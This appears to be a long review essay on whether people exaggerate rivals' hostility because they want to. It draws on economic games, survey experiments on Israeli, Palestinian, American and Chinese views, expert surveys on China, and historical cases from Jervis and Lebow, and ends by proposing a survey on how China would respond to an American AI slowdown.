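The experimenters set the limits at random, so the higher limit must have made Allocators more cynical, but not necessarily because they wanted an excuse. Ging-Jehli, Schneider and Weber (2019), in *On Self-Serving Strategic Beliefs*, mention the "curse of knowledge", people's difficulty in setting aside what they know when they guess what others think. In the second version, a Seller does better with the side payment only if he expects to keep fewer than five tokens. An Allocator about to take seven might forget that the Seller doesn't know this and expect him to act as if he did. People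 may also judge others by themselves, so an Allocator who has just taken seven tokens might conclude that most people are greedy.

Di Tella and Perez-Truglia looked for further evidence of motive among the Allocators who could take eight tokens but took two or fewer. These Allocators had nothing to excuse, and they thought no worse of Sellers than Allocators with the lower limit did. This evidence is weaker than the main result because these Allocators chose to take little, and they may have done so because they already thought well of Sellers.

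### Cynical compared with whom?

Ging-Jehli and her co-authors had independently designed a different test, the pre-emptive taking game. Ann and Bob each start with ten chips, worth 2 Swiss francs apiece. Ann can take any even number of Bob's chips. Bob can then spend any chips he has left, taking two of Ann's for each one he spends. If Ann takes six, Bob can spend his last four to take eight, which leaves them with eight each. If she takes all ten, he has none left to spend and can't take any of hers.

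The researchers assigned 80 people to play Ann, 80 to play Bob, and 80 to be neutral observers. The observers read the same instructions and could earn money by correctly guessing what the players would do. The observers gained nothing by thinking ill of Bob, so their guesses show what people believe about him when they don't need an excuse.

Fifty of the 80 Anns took everything. They expected that Bob would have taken 8.2 chips on average if they had left him alone, whereas the other Anns expected 4.2. The first group may have been making excuses, or they may have taken everything because they honestly feared Bob, so it is more useful to compare all the Anns with the observers. On average, the Anns expected Bob to take 6.7 chips, the observers expected 6.3, and the Bobs, who had to choose in advance what they would do in each case, took 5.6. These differences could easily be due to chance,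 but with groups of this size, the experiment could have missed a real gap of nearly two chips between Anns and observers.

This result seems to contradict Di Tella and colleagues, who found that the opportunity to take made people more cynical. Ging-Jehli and colleagues explained the difference by the standard each experiment had used. Di Tella and colleagues had compared Allocators who could take a lot with Allocators who could take a little, and most of the Sellers in Argentina had taken the side payment. Ging-Jehli and colleagues repeated the second version in Zurich with 106 pairs of players and also asked 55 neutral observers to guess. The table gives the average estimate of how many Sellers took the payment and how many actually did.

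| Experiment | Allocators who could take 2 | Allocators who could take 8 | Neutral observers | Sellers who took the payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina, first version | 49% | 69% | not asked | 75% |
| Argentina, second version | 48% | 64% | not asked | 66% |
| Zurich | 33% | 47% | 46% | 42% |

In all three experiments, Allocators who could take more tokens were more cynical than those who could take fewer. But they were not much more cynical than the facts warranted, and in Argentina they slightly underestimated the corruption. The Allocators who could take only two tokens were more mistaken, because they thought too well of their partners.

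Di Tella and colleagues estimated undistorted beliefs with a treatment in which Allocators had to take a fixed number of tokens and so had no choice to justify. Their average guess was 56 per cent, about midway between the two groups in the second version, which would suggest that the higher limit made people too cynical and the lower one too trusting. Ging-Jehli and colleagues object that these Allocators still had a partner, whom they might prefer to think well of, and that removing the choice altered the game. The treatment produced only about 15 usable answers. The Zurich observers are a better standard, although they took part in separate sessions.

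The observers also provide some evidence about the curse of knowledge. Some had read instructions that let the Allocator take up to two tokens, and others had read instructions that allowed up to eight. Their guesses did not differ significantly, so knowing the limit was probably not enough to make people cynical, though 55 observers are too few to rule out a small effect.

Ging-Jehli and colleagues offer a simple model of why an opportunity to take might remove a flattering belief instead of creating a hostile one. Ann cares about Bob, and cares more if he is a deserving person. Whatever she leaves him gives her more satisfaction if she believes he deserves it, so she would like to believe that he does. Self-deception has a cost, which includes the money she loses by guessing wrongly. If this cost rises with the square of her error, the model gives:

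Ann's belief that Bob is undeserving = *p* − *D* × *v* ÷ 2*k*

Here *p* is the true probability that Bob is undeserving, *D* is how much more Ann cares about him if he is deserving, *v* is the value to Bob of what she leaves him, and *k* is how steeply the penalty for self-deception rises. Suppose *p* is 0.5 and *D* ÷ 2*k* is 0.2. If Ann has to leave Bob a lot, so that *v* is 0.9, she puts the probability that he is undeserving at 0.32. If she can take nearly everything, so that *v* is 0.2, she puts it at 0.46. Her estimate rises as she takes more, but it never exceeds the true probability.

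The Zurich experiment tested the model on new data, and the results fit. But the model rules out excessive cynicism by assumption, because Ann's only motive in it is to think well of Bob. That motive depends on her caring about him, so if *D* is zero, her belief is accurate. A government that doesn't care what happens to a rival, peaceful or not, would therefore have no such motive to be charitable.

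### Attempts to repeat the result

Verrina (2025), in *Upset but (almost) correct*, repeated the first version of the corruption game in Cologne with 59 Allocators, nearly twice as many as in the original, and got the opposite result. Of the Allocators who could take only two tokens, 86 per cent thought their Seller had taken the side payment, compared with 57 per cent of those who could take eight. In fact, 80 per cent of Sellers took it. On the paid question about all the Sellers, the two groups' average guesses differed in the same direction, but not significantly.

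The Cologne experiment changed some details of the original. Allocators in Cologne knew from the start that there was a limit, while those in the first version in Argentina learned of it only when they came to divide the tokens. The side payment was also more tempting in Cologne, where a Seller who kept his 10 tokens earned €7.50 with it and €5 without it. In Argentina, he would have earned the same either way. Because Sellers in Cologne had such an obvious reason to take the payment, Allocators should have had less room to believe what suited them. That might explain why the original gap disappeared, but not why it reversed.

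Ahumada, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Well Excuse Me! Replicating and Connecting Excuse-Seeking Behaviors*, repeated three well-known experiments on excuses for selfishness, including the corruption game. They report broadly replicating its core findings, with smaller effects and some failures on secondary measures. Verrina interprets their results less favourably because the guesses about all the Sellers, which he treats as the main measure, showed no significant effect. Ahumada and colleagues also found no sign that people who made excuses in one experiment tended to make them in the others, which would be expected if excuse-making were a stable trait.

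Together, these experiments give moderate support to the claim that people with more to gain from taking think worse of the person they take from, but almost none to the stronger claim that they think worse of others than the facts warrant. So even if a government has suddenly become suspicious of a rival because it now wants to act, its new view may still be more accurate than its old one.

Another excuse, "if I don't do it, someone else will", concerns what third parties would do. Ging-Jehli and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment by Bartling and Özdemir in which people did not use this excuse where a strong social norm applied. People may use it more freely where the norm is weak or disputed.

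### Assigned sides

Players in the corruption game want an excuse for themselves. Advocates instead have the job of arguing for one side, and they may come to believe their own case.

Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues tested this with a legal dispute. Everyone read the same case, but some people learned which side they were on before reading it and others afterwards. Both groups had the same interest in winning. If those who knew their side in advance disagree more about what a judge will award, or fail to settle more often, the cause must be how they read the case. Di Tella and Perez-Truglia summarise the research as showing that the bias comes from evaluating information selectively and causes negotiations to break down.

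Timing also mattered in Tetlock's accountability experiments, where a warning helped only if people received it before they saw the evidence. Someone who learns his side early can weigh each fact by whether it helps him, whereas someone who learns it later has already formed an opinion and has to argue against what he remembers. An agency that wants an impartial estimate of a rival would therefore do better to have analysts read the file before they learn which policy their minister prefers.

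Real negotiators show a similar pattern. In American pay disputes, teachers' unions and school boards support their claims by pointing to districts they consider comparable. Di Tella and Perez-Truglia cite a 1996 study by Babcock, Wang and Loewenstein, which found that negotiators' choices of districts were biased and that the bias was correlated with strikes. The motive is harder to establish here, because a negotiator who names a well-paid district may think the comparison is fair, or may know it isn't and hope to get a better deal. Deliberate exaggeration would also make strikes more likely if the other side refused to believe it.

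Murrie and colleagues (2013) told forensic experts which side had hired them and found role-induced bias, even though experts' reputations depend on being right. The experts learned nothing about the person they were assessing from knowing who the client was, so prior beliefs are a poor explanation. Being on a side was enough to bias them, and they did not need to dislike anyone or profit from a particular verdict. This is troubling for governments that hire contractors to assess threats.

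In a trial, each side can hire an expert, and a judge who hears both can allow for their loyalties. Foreign policy often lacks this safeguard. If every expert on a rival works for the same government, they may all err in the same direction, and their agreement may look like strong evidence.

### Striking first from fear or for gain

A person may attack because he thinks the other person is about to attack, or because he wants what the other has. Only the first motive requires a belief about the other's intentions, but someone with the second may claim that belief as an excuse. It is hard to tell these people apart in the pre-emptive taking game, because taking everything is Ann's most profitable choice whatever she thinks of Bob. She ends with 20 chips, instead of 10 if he is harmless or as few as zero if he is greedy.

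The Bobs' answers show what would have happened to an Ann who took less. The last column gives what she held after her own move, minus the average amount the Bobs took.

| Chips Ann takes | Most that Bob can take back | Average that Bobs took | Ann's average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5.6 | 4.4 |
| 2 | 12 | 8.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 12 | 9.6 | 4.4 |
| 6 | 8 | 7.5 | 8.5 |
| 8 | 4 | 3.9 | 14.1 |
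| 10 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Bobs took 56 per cent of what they could when Ann took nothing, 71 per cent when she took two chips, and 94 per cent when she took six. An Ann who took two chips as a precaution would have faced a greedier Bob and ended up poorer than if she had taken nothing. She might then have concluded that she had been right about him, though her own theft probably accounted for part of his behaviour. Some of the increase may instead be due to need, because Bob had fewer chips after Ann took some of his.

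First-strike games, such as those of Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013) and Abbink and de Haan (2014), distinguish attacks made out of fear from attacks made for gain. To use invented numbers, suppose that attacking costs a player 10 and wins him nothing, but stops the other player from attacking, and that a player who is attacked loses 60. If only one player can attack, he has nothing to gain or fear, so any attacks must come from spite or confusion. If both can attack, a player who thinks he will be attacked with probability *q* expects to lose 60 × *q* by waiting, so attacking is worthwhile once *q* exceeds one in six. The increase in attacks when both players can attack therefore measures how much of the violence comes from fear.

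In this example of the security dilemma, neither player would gain if both attacked, and both might prefer peace. Even with no real hostility at the start, each could still attack because he thinks the other is afraid, or because he thinks the other thinks he is afraid.

A player who attacks out of fear is not necessarily exaggerating the threat. If one in five players in a group attacks, a player who strikes first has judged the odds well enough. To detect threat inflation, an experimenter also has to ask players what they expect others to do and compare their answers with what others actually do, as Ging-Jehli and colleagues did. A player with a grudge, or one who stood to keep the other's money, would have a reason to overestimate *q*. A frightened player with nothing to gain would not, and might prefer to believe that the other player would never attack.

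### Outcomes people dread

That preference can produce complacency. Engelmann and colleagues (2024) show that people underestimate the likelihood of outcomes they dread. Someone waiting for a possible harm feels better at once if he believes it is unlikely, and suffers from the mistake only later. The need for precaution should lead him to judge the harm more likely, but only if he can do something about it and thinking about it leads him to act.

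Many older experiments had similar results. Ging-Jehli and colleagues cite research showing that people are too optimistic about their own futures and about how much control they have. In a study by Andreoni and Sanchez, players expected others to be more trusting and trustworthy than they turned out to be. Looking broadly at the literature, Ging-Jehli and colleagues find little evidence that people systematically bias their beliefs in a negative direction.

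This conclusion is probably too sweeping for judgements about rivals. In most of that research, the pleasant belief is also the useful one. People who expect good health, for example, gain nothing by imagining that they are ill. With rivals, the unpleasant belief can be the useful one, since a missile manufacturer can benefit from imagining an enemy. The assigned-side experiments suggest that people can come to believe whatever their role requires, and some roles require people to warn that a rival is dangerous.

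In the experiments, alarm is more likely when believing that the other side is hostile gives someone permission to do what he already wants to do, or when his job is to argue that the danger is real. Alarm should also be more likely when someone else pays for the response, since players in the games pay for their own errors, while officials can often pass the cost to taxpayers. Denial is more likely when the believer himself would be harmed and gains nothing from the warning. It may also be more likely when he has to keep dealing with the other side and can do little to protect himself, like the Allocators who could take only two tokens. A hotel owner in a border town who depends on visitors from the neighbouring country has several of these reasons to think well of that country.

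Both sets of reasons can apply to one person. A defence minister may want a larger army and also dread a war in which her children would fight. No experiment described here measures which wish would affect her beliefs more. She might even overestimate the neighbour's hostility when she asks for money and underestimate the chance of war when she decides how far to provoke that neighbour.

### From small games to states

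The stakes in these games are small. In the first Argentine experiment, players earned enough to buy about three lunches in the university cafeteria. A larger prize would give people more reason to deceive themselves, but being wrong also does more harm in a conflict between states, so we can't assume that the laboratory effect grows in proportion to the stakes.

Players also had almost no evidence to distort. They read some rules and guessed what a stranger would do. Di Tella and Perez-Truglia note that their design prevented players from learning selectively. In Kunda's account, wishes influence beliefs mostly through the search for supporting facts, so a game with so little to search may understate the bias. An intelligence service has far more to search, but it also has a history of dealings with the rival, and some of its reports will be hard to explain away.

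The players' moral position also differs from an official's. Taking a stranger's earnings looks selfish, so a decent person needs an excuse. An official who arms against a rival can tell himself that it is his duty to protect his country, and may not need to believe that the rival is wicked. If the need for an excuse drives the bias, he could be less prone to it than a student who can take eight tokens. But he may still need to persuade a parliament or an ally, which gives him a reason to exaggerate that no player in the corruption game had.

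Governments also divide the work of a single Allocator among many people. One office collects the reports, another writes the estimate, and a minister who has read neither may make the decision. The people with the most to gain may not form the belief themselves, but they can choose whom to employ and whose estimate to read. A state could therefore badly overestimate the threat from a rival even if none of its analysts had deceived themselves.

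The standard of accuracy is the hardest thing to apply to international crises. The experimenters could count how many Sellers took the side payment, and nothing the Allocators believed could change that number. Nobody can repeat an international crisis many times to calculate how often the other side attacks.

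## Survey experiments on how people judge rival states

In a survey experiment, researchers describe the same real adversary to hundreds of people, change one detail at random, and compare the answers, which they can't do with an actual crisis. Respondents often already know and fear the adversary, unlike the students in the games, who guessed what an anonymous Seller would do. But researchers usually can't check whether the respondents' answers are right, as they could in the games.

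### One peace plan, two authors

Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002), in *Reactive Devaluation of an "Israeli" vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, varied who had supposedly written a peace plan. In their first study, Israeli Jews read a real Israeli plan and liked it less when told it came from the Palestinians than when told it came from the Israeli government. In the second study, Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs both thought less of a Palestinian plan when they believed it came from the other side. Psychologists call this reactive devaluation, which means valuing a proposal less because an opponent made it.

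The prior-beliefs objection applies to this result too, even though it looks like a clear case of wanting the enemy to be wrong. An Israeli who expects Palestinian negotiators to offer plans that are bad for Israel has reason to think worse of a plan when she learns that they wrote it.

Hawks, who favour confronting a rival, also differed from doves, who favour compromise. Maoz and colleagues found that Jewish hawks, like Arabs, considered a proposal from a dovish Israeli government relatively bad for their own people and good for their adversaries, while Jewish doves did not. The hawks and doves had the same country to protect, so nationality alone can't explain the result. The hawks may have distrusted the government's judgement or wanted its policy to fail. The experiment shows bias in the sense that people judged the proposal differently depending on its named author, but it doesn't show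 their motive.

A third study looked at how people interpret a plan's terms. To take an invented example, a promise of "security arrangements" might suggest border patrols if a friend offers it and a military occupation if an enemy does. Two readers of the same text may therefore be judging different plans. Whatever the cause, a state's concessions lose some of their value when it offers them, even if it sincerely wants to settle a dispute.

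### Love for one's own side and hatred for the other

In *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict* (2014), Waytz, Young and Ginges asked people why each side in a conflict fights. In one study, 285 American Democrats and Republicans rated the motives of either their own party or the other one. In two more, 497 Israelis and 1,266 Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza rated the motives of both peoples. For example, the researchers asked Israelis why many Israelis supported bombing Gaza: "Is it because of their love of Israel?" and "Is it because they hate Palestinians?" The table gives the average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7 for the Americans and from 1 to 4 for the Israelis and Palestinians.

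| Who answered | Own side's love | Own side's hate | Other side's love | Other side's hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American partisans | 4.47 | 3.63 | 3.53 | 4.56 |
| Israelis | 3.10 | 2.30 | 2.23 | 3.27 |
| Palestinians | 3.34 | 3.29 | 2.77 | 3.45 |

All three groups thought their own side was motivated more by love than by hate, and the other side more by hate. Among Palestinians, the difference for their own side was very small.

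Waytz and colleagues use "bias" to mean a tendency in people's answers, not necessarily an error. Israelis rated Palestinian hatred at 3.27, almost the same as Palestinians' own rating of 3.29. The two groups disagreed much more about Palestinians' love for their own side, which Israelis rated at 2.23 and Palestinians at 3.34. Israelis may have judged the hatred about right and underestimated the other motive. They may also have been right about both, since people tend to describe themselves kindly.

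A fourth study, of another 498 Israelis, found that those who attributed Palestinian violence more to hatred were less willing to negotiate and less likely to say they would vote for a peace deal. The correlations were weak. The one with willingness to negotiate was −0.23, so the two measures shared about 5 per cent of their variation. People who had already decided against negotiating may also have found hatred a convenient explanation for the violence.

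The fifth study comes closest to testing for a motive. Waytz and colleagues recruited 331 American partisans and offered half of them a $12 bonus for accurately judging the other party's motives. Participants who weren't offered the bonus rated hate as a motive at 5.27 and love at 3.89. Those who were offered it reversed the usual pattern, rating hate at 4.35 and love at 4.70, and described their opponents about as kindly as participants had described their own parties.

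If people believe the worst of their opponents because they enjoy doing so, a reward for accuracy should make them stop, and it did. But Waytz and colleagues point out that the money may also have made people think harder about what the other side feels, which would correct an error even if it had no motive behind it. The researchers also told everyone that they would judge accuracy by comparing the answers with those of the opposing party. Participants who wanted the bonus therefore had a reason to guess how their opponents would describe themselves, which they could do without changing their minds about them.

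Some evidence suggests the change was more than a guess at the right answer. People offered the bonus were also more optimistic about reaching agreement, at 3.52 on a seven-point scale against 3.14 for those not offered it, and less inclined to think the other party could never change. Their willingness to negotiate did not rise significantly. Waytz and colleagues tested the bonus only on supporters of American political parties, and they say it may work less well in violent conflicts.

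### Seeing the dispute from the other side

If people misjudge rivals because they forget how their own country looks to the other side, the obvious remedy is to have them imagine the rival's point of view. Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024) tested this in *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, using parallel survey experiments in China and the United States. In both countries they found evidence of the thinking behind the security dilemma, and Kertzer's summary describes it as especially pronounced among the Chinese respondents.

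Taking the other side's perspective changed which policies people favoured, but often towards escalation. The three political scientists conclude that their colleagues had overstated the benefits of empathy, and Quek adds in a summary of the work that it can backfire when people perceive a threat to their identity or goals. An American who imagines the South China Sea as Beijing sees it might realise that China is frightened, but he might equally realise, correctly, that China wants the sea very much and will not give it up, which gives him a better reason to prepare. Abbe (2026), in *Perceiving a Competitor*, a review of research on American and Chinese patterns of judgement, also sees risks in relying on empathy to correct misperception.

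Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, surveyed both publics in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They reminded people of things that should make a rival less frightening, such as trade between the two countries, nuclear weapons, or the other side having the same fears. None of these reminders easily reduced the sense of threat. People may hold on to their fears because they want to, but the reminders would also fail if people had already taken trade and nuclear weapons into account.

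*The Damocles Delusion* reports experiments in the United States and China which found that feeling that one's country is powerful makes threats seem larger. The proposed explanation is that power encourages people to rely on gut feelings and prior beliefs, which would make this an unmotivated bias. The corruption game, in which Allocators who could take more tokens thought worse of the Seller, suggests that the bias could instead be motivated. A powerful state can also take more, and its citizens may want an excuse for doing so. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to vary how powerful people feel without varying what their country could gain by acting.

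### Do common biases favour hawks?

In 2007 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon argued that the biases psychologists have documented mostly favour hawks. If they are right, leaders who hear equally good arguments from a hawk and a dove will tend to find the hawk more convincing.

Researchers have linked at least three biases to hawkish choices. Reactive devaluation makes a rival's offers look worse than they are. Intentionality bias, the tendency to see actions as deliberate, makes an accident look like a provocation. People also take more risks when they face a loss, so a leader who is losing a war may keep fighting rather than accept a bad settlement. The results on love and hate would fit this list, since a rival who acts out of hatred seems hard to compromise with.

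States make decisions in groups, but *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision-Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) found that groups were as biased as individuals. It tested these three biases in three large group experiments. The result held with or without a leader, and diverse groups did no better than groups of similar people. Individuals' errors cancel out in a group only if they differ, and the participants tended to make the same one. In a later experiment, Wayne, Mukaigawara and colleagues (2025) found that groups initially judged an adversary more resolute than individuals did, then changed their minds less when they received new information.

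Kahneman and Renshon's claim is about policy, and a government can adopt a hawkish policy without an inflated view of the threat. Overconfidence can lead it into war because it thinks the enemy is weak and will soon give up. A hawk would welcome that decision, even though it comes from underestimating the rival.

The same bias can favour either hawks or doves. The policy from the first section costs 50 and prevents a loss of 100 if the rival is hostile. If the probability of hostility is 0.55, the policy is worthwhile, because the expected loss without it is 55. But paying for the policy means accepting a certain loss, and someone who takes risks to avoid losses may side with the doves, saving the 50 and hoping that the rival is peaceful. People who underestimate the outcomes they dread, as some did in the earlier experiments, may also side with the doves.

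A list of biases can't establish which way leaders err overall, because that depends on how strong each bias is and how often it operates. The evidence supports the narrower claim that people readily discount a rival's offers and suspect its motives, and that discussion among colleagues doesn't eliminate this tendency. Haste may make it worse. In *Shooting from the Hip*, Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer find that intuitive thinkers favour retaliation and standing firm, while careful thinkers tend to favour diplomacy. Their evidence includes an experiment with time pressure and an analysis of texts from American officials in the Cold War. It doesn't imply that people who decide hastily want conflict.

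### Officials and the public

Most of these participants were ordinary citizens, who do not decide whether to go to war. In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, Kertzer (2022) compared 162 pairs of results from experiments that gave political elites and members of the public the same treatment. He concluded that political scientists exaggerate the difference between the two groups. Elites and the public often hold different opinions on policy, but much of that gap reflects who makes up each group, and elites' expertise explains less of it than scholars assume.

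In *The Elusive Consensus*, Lin and Ralston (2026) surveyed 1,270 American foreign policy experts and 1,931 members of the public in December 2022. The experts included 255 people who had held fairly senior posts under George W. Bush, Obama or Trump. Respondents used a scale from 0 to 6 to respond to the statement that China's Belt and Road Initiative, its programme of building ports, railways and other infrastructure abroad, "is a threat to US national interest". The former policymakers rated the threat between 0.82 and 1.07 points higher than think-tank researchers, academics and the public did.

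They may have seen secret evidence that justified their concern, spent years in jobs that centered on looking for threats, or gained budgets or importance from the threat. Alarmed people may also be more likely to seek such jobs. The survey can't separate these explanations. Specialists differed in a similar way. Security experts at think tanks were about half a point more worried than their colleagues, and East Asia experts were 0.3 to 0.4 points less worried than other respondents. Lin and Ralston attribute this to professional training, and suggest that security experts see great-power war everywhere while East Asia experts can get too close to their subject. But self-interest could also explain the difference, since a security expert's career benefits when China is dangerous and an East Asia expert may need to keep visiting it. Training and self-interest are also both possible explanations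 for the views of the sales executives who thought their company should spend more on sales.

Party made a bigger difference among policymakers than among the public. In the policymaker sample, Republicans rated the threat 1.05 points higher than Democrats did, while in the public sample the gap was 0.28 points. Experience in government evidently had not brought the two parties to the same view.

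Lin and Ralston also tested whether China could reassure Americans. Everyone read that China's foreign minister had called concerns about the programme in Africa overstated, and some read one of three reasons:

- China was waiving and restructuring African debts, which costs it money;
- the programme could benefit everyone, including the United States;
- China was investing in Africa just as the United States did, so criticism was unfair.

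The message about debt relief lowered the threat rating by half a point among think-tank researchers. The appeal to fairness raised it by about 0.23 points among both policymakers and the public. The appeal to mutual benefit lowered it by about half a point among Republican experts, security experts and East Asia experts. None of the three messages seemed to reassure policymakers as a group. With three messages and this many subgroups, a few differences will appear by chance, so the individual results need to be replicated before they guide diplomacy. Still, the results show that many experts will respond to a rival's reassurance, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that all experts need an enemy.

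Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) found that costly signals changed how both members of the Knesset and the Israeli public judged a state's resolve. The legislators' general outlook on foreign policy affected how credible they found a signal more than their military or political experience did.

Officials can also misjudge people they have no reason to fear. In *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (2026), Kertzer, Busby and colleagues compared surveys of 4,852 American foreign policy elites and 13,687 members of the public from 2004 to 2024. The elites consistently thought the public was more isolationist than it was. They seemed to rely mainly on a stereotype of ordinary Americans, and much less on projecting their own views. If officials can hold a false stereotype of their own voters for 20 years despite opinion polls, they can probably hold one of a foreign government without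 any motive to do so.

The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman studied overconfidence among national security officials in 2025. Lin and Ralston report that statements his participants considered 90 per cent likely to be true were true only 58 per cent of the time. Of the participants, 96 per cent would have done better if they had been less certain in every judgement. Measuring overconfidence this way requires officials to make many estimates on questions with known answers. A later section covers intelligence forecasts scored in the same way.

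Overconfidence can make officials either too alarmed or too complacent about a rival. An official who is 90 per cent sure that a rival is peaceful will think it barely worth paying 10 to prevent a loss of 100. If he is right only as often as Friedman's participants were, the chance of hostility is really 42 per cent, and the precaution is worth 42. An official who is 90 per cent sure that the rival is hostile would pay up to 90 for the same precaution, when it is worth only 58. Both officials could make these mistakes without any motive to be overconfident, although a government that promotes people who sound certain would give them one.

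### What experts say when they give their names

Surveys record what people are willing to say, which may differ from what they believe. In *Under Pressure*, Cerny and Truex (2024) looked for this difference among 495 American foreign policy professionals, most of them at think tanks. About half answered anonymously, while the others had to enter their names, which only the researchers would see. If ambition makes people talk tough about China, the named group should have sounded tougher.

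Overall, named respondents were somewhat more likely to call China an enemy, but the difference could have been due to chance. Cerny and Truex had also predicted that junior professionals would be the most affected, but the experiment did not support this.

They did find a difference among the 108 people who said that they or their colleagues had felt social pressure to express certain views on China. On several questions, those in this group who had given their names were a quarter to half a point more hawkish on a five-point scale than those who had not. For example, they were more likely to call China an enemy and to favour defending Taiwan. In 55 interviews, the researchers heard of people who privately held moderate views but emphasised threats in their advice so that others would listen, with a result that one interviewee called "hawkflation".

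Of these surveys, this one comes closest to detecting strategic exaggeration, because it compares what people say with and without their names attached. Career concerns affect what people say, but that leaves open whether they also change what people believe.

The evidence has weaknesses. Cerny and Truex had not planned to analyze the pressured group. They asked about pressure at the end of the survey, after half the respondents had given their names, which may have affected who admitted to feeling it. Some people, especially those with warmer views of China, also quit when asked for a name. This would make the remaining named group look more hawkish, but Cerny and Truex argue that it hid part of the real effect because those who quit had the most to conceal.

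The survey also suggests that American experts do not all agree about China. Of those who answered anonymously, about 33 per cent agreed that China "presents a 'whole-of-society threat' to the United States", and 49 per cent disagreed. Ninety-three per cent opposed declaring a new Cold War. These figures are weighted to adjust for the small number of Republicans who took part. Only 6.3 per cent of the people invited completed the survey, so the most cautious or the most hawkish may not have responded.

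### Asking about AI

Neither Lin and Ralston nor Cerny and Truex asked about AI, so their results are a poor guide to what Americans think China wants from it. Cerny and Truex's respondents viewed China coldly, rating it 33 out of 100 on average, yet few wanted a Cold War and most favoured cooperation on shared concerns. Someone who dislikes the Chinese government may still expect it to be cautious with a dangerous technology.

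A survey should ask directly what China would do if the United States slowed down on AI. "Is China a threat in AI?" mixes up capabilities and intentions, and "Is China racing to build AGI?" leaves out how China would respond to a slowdown. The survey should put the same question to Americans and Chinese, ask each public what its own government would do, and compare the answers, as Waytz and colleagues did with Israelis and Palestinians. An experimenter could then test for motivated reasoning by paying some respondents for correctly predicting the other public's answers, though those answers may not match what the other government would do.

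## Historical case studies of leaders and their adversaries

Leaders in a real crisis suffer the consequences of misjudging a rival, unlike survey respondents who misjudge China. They also leave letters, minutes and memoranda that show how they reached their judgements. Historians have to infer a leader's motives from what he stood to gain, how he treated unwelcome evidence and when he changed his mind.

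### How an image of a rival survives

Jervis set out 14 hypotheses on misperception in his 1968 article and returned to the subject in a 1976 book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*. His first hypothesis is that decision-makers fit new information into the theories and images they already hold. They do this more when the evidence is ambiguous and when they are more confident in the theory.

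In April 1940, the British and the Norwegians detected German ships moving towards Norway. They expected the Germans to try to break through the British blockade into the Atlantic, and the ships' initial course was consistent with that. It was equally consistent with an invasion of Norway, which followed. Jervis thought the officials were a little too confident, though not foolish, because they had taken the ships' course as confirmation of a breakout when both explanations predicted it.

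Fitting evidence to a theory is often reasonable. An astronomer who abandoned his theories after every odd observation would make little progress, and leaders have a further reason to distrust surprising reports, since rivals try to deceive them. But in 1795, the astronomer Lalande noticed that a star seemed to have moved, assumed he had made a mistake, and so missed discovering Neptune. Jervis thought that leaders and scholars more often keep a view for too long than give it up too easily. Keeping it is easier when contradictory evidence arrives bit by bit, because they can explain away each piece separately.

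A leader's reputation for aggression can also outlast his aggressive policy. For at least ten years after the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71, most European statesmen believed that Bismarck had aggressive plans, although by then he mainly wanted to preserve the status quo. His manoeuvres to keep the peace looked much like those he had used earlier to prepare for war.

### More hostile, more united and more deliberate

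Jervis also proposed that leaders tend to see other states as more hostile than they are. He believed that leaders had wrongly suspected a major hostile plan more often than an aggressor had lulled them. He still held this view in 1988, when he described British judgements of Germany in the 1930s and Israeli judgements of Egypt in 1973 as rare exceptions. He did not count cases, so this is his expert impression, not a measured rate.

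Several of his other hypotheses help explain why this would happen. Leaders see a rival as more united and its actions as more deliberate than they are. They know about the quarrels and ignored instructions behind their own policies, but see only the results of the rival's policies. During the dispute between the United States and Germany over Samoa in the late 1880s, agents there behaved provocatively. Each government tended to assume the other's agents were carrying out official policy, and became more suspicious.

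Leaders also tend to credit their own influence when a rival does what they want, and to blame the rival's motives when it does not. When the new Bolshevik government changed its position on several matters after some Americans protested, the protesters thought they were largely responsible. Jervis observed that this belief is gratifying, but that people also know more about their own efforts than about the other influences on a government.

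Leaders whose aims are harmless assume that their rivals know this. In 1950, as American troops advanced through Korea towards the Yalu River on the Chinese border, Dean Acheson said there was no danger that China would intervene to defend itself, because the Chinese understood that America did not threaten them. When China did intervene, American leaders still held this mistaken assumption and so, as Jervis recounts, attributed the intervention to unremitting hostility.

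Few people manage to see their own country as a rival does. In 1907 Thomas Sanderson, a former head of the British Foreign Office, answered a memorandum that called Germany a threat. He wrote that to foreign readers of British newspapers the Empire must resemble "some huge giant sprawling all over the globe", but he persuaded few of his countrymen.

Most of these biases are unmotivated. They arise because people know much more about themselves than about others, so a leader could show them even towards a rival he wants to trust. Jervis's account therefore predicts that even a government that gains nothing from exaggerating a rival's hostility will exaggerate it somewhat.

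### Leaders who need a belief

Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein, who wrote *Psychology and Deterrence* (1985) with Jervis, give motive a larger role. They argue that leaders under domestic or strategic pressure believe what must be true for their policy to work. A prime minister who will lose office if she backs down in a dispute, for example, has a strong motive to believe that the other side will back down first.

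According to Jervis, leaders who expect diplomacy to fail and their military position to worsen may exaggerate their chance of winning a war now, because otherwise they would have to admit that they have no good options. Japan's leaders in 1941 could avoid war only by giving up their domination of China, which they thought would mean sacrificing their survival as a nation. They also wrongly believed that the United States would be willing to fight a limited war and lose it.

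Desperate leaders do not always deceive themselves. Before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, its army put the chance of victory at fifty-fifty and its navy expected to lose half its forces. Jervis thought that Japan's leaders in 1941 would not have needed to expect victory to go to war either, given how much they thought they would lose by staying at peace.

Jervis came to give motive more weight. In 1968, he doubted that wishes had much effect on leaders' perceptions, but *Deterrence and Perception* (winter 1982–83) described one important British error as mainly motivated. He considered an error unmotivated if decision-makers would have corrected it had someone pointed it out.

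Later still, in *Psychology and Security*, Jervis called his neglect of emotion in the 1976 book "blinkered". For example, he had tried to explain people's habit of believing that the policy they favour is better in every respect as a limit on how they think, but he came to believe that they find it painful to admit what their policy will sacrifice. He thought that Bush administration officials sincerely felt threatened by Iraq in 2002 and early 2003, and that they could not bring themselves to see that an occupation would probably be long and costly, because that would have been an argument against the invasion.

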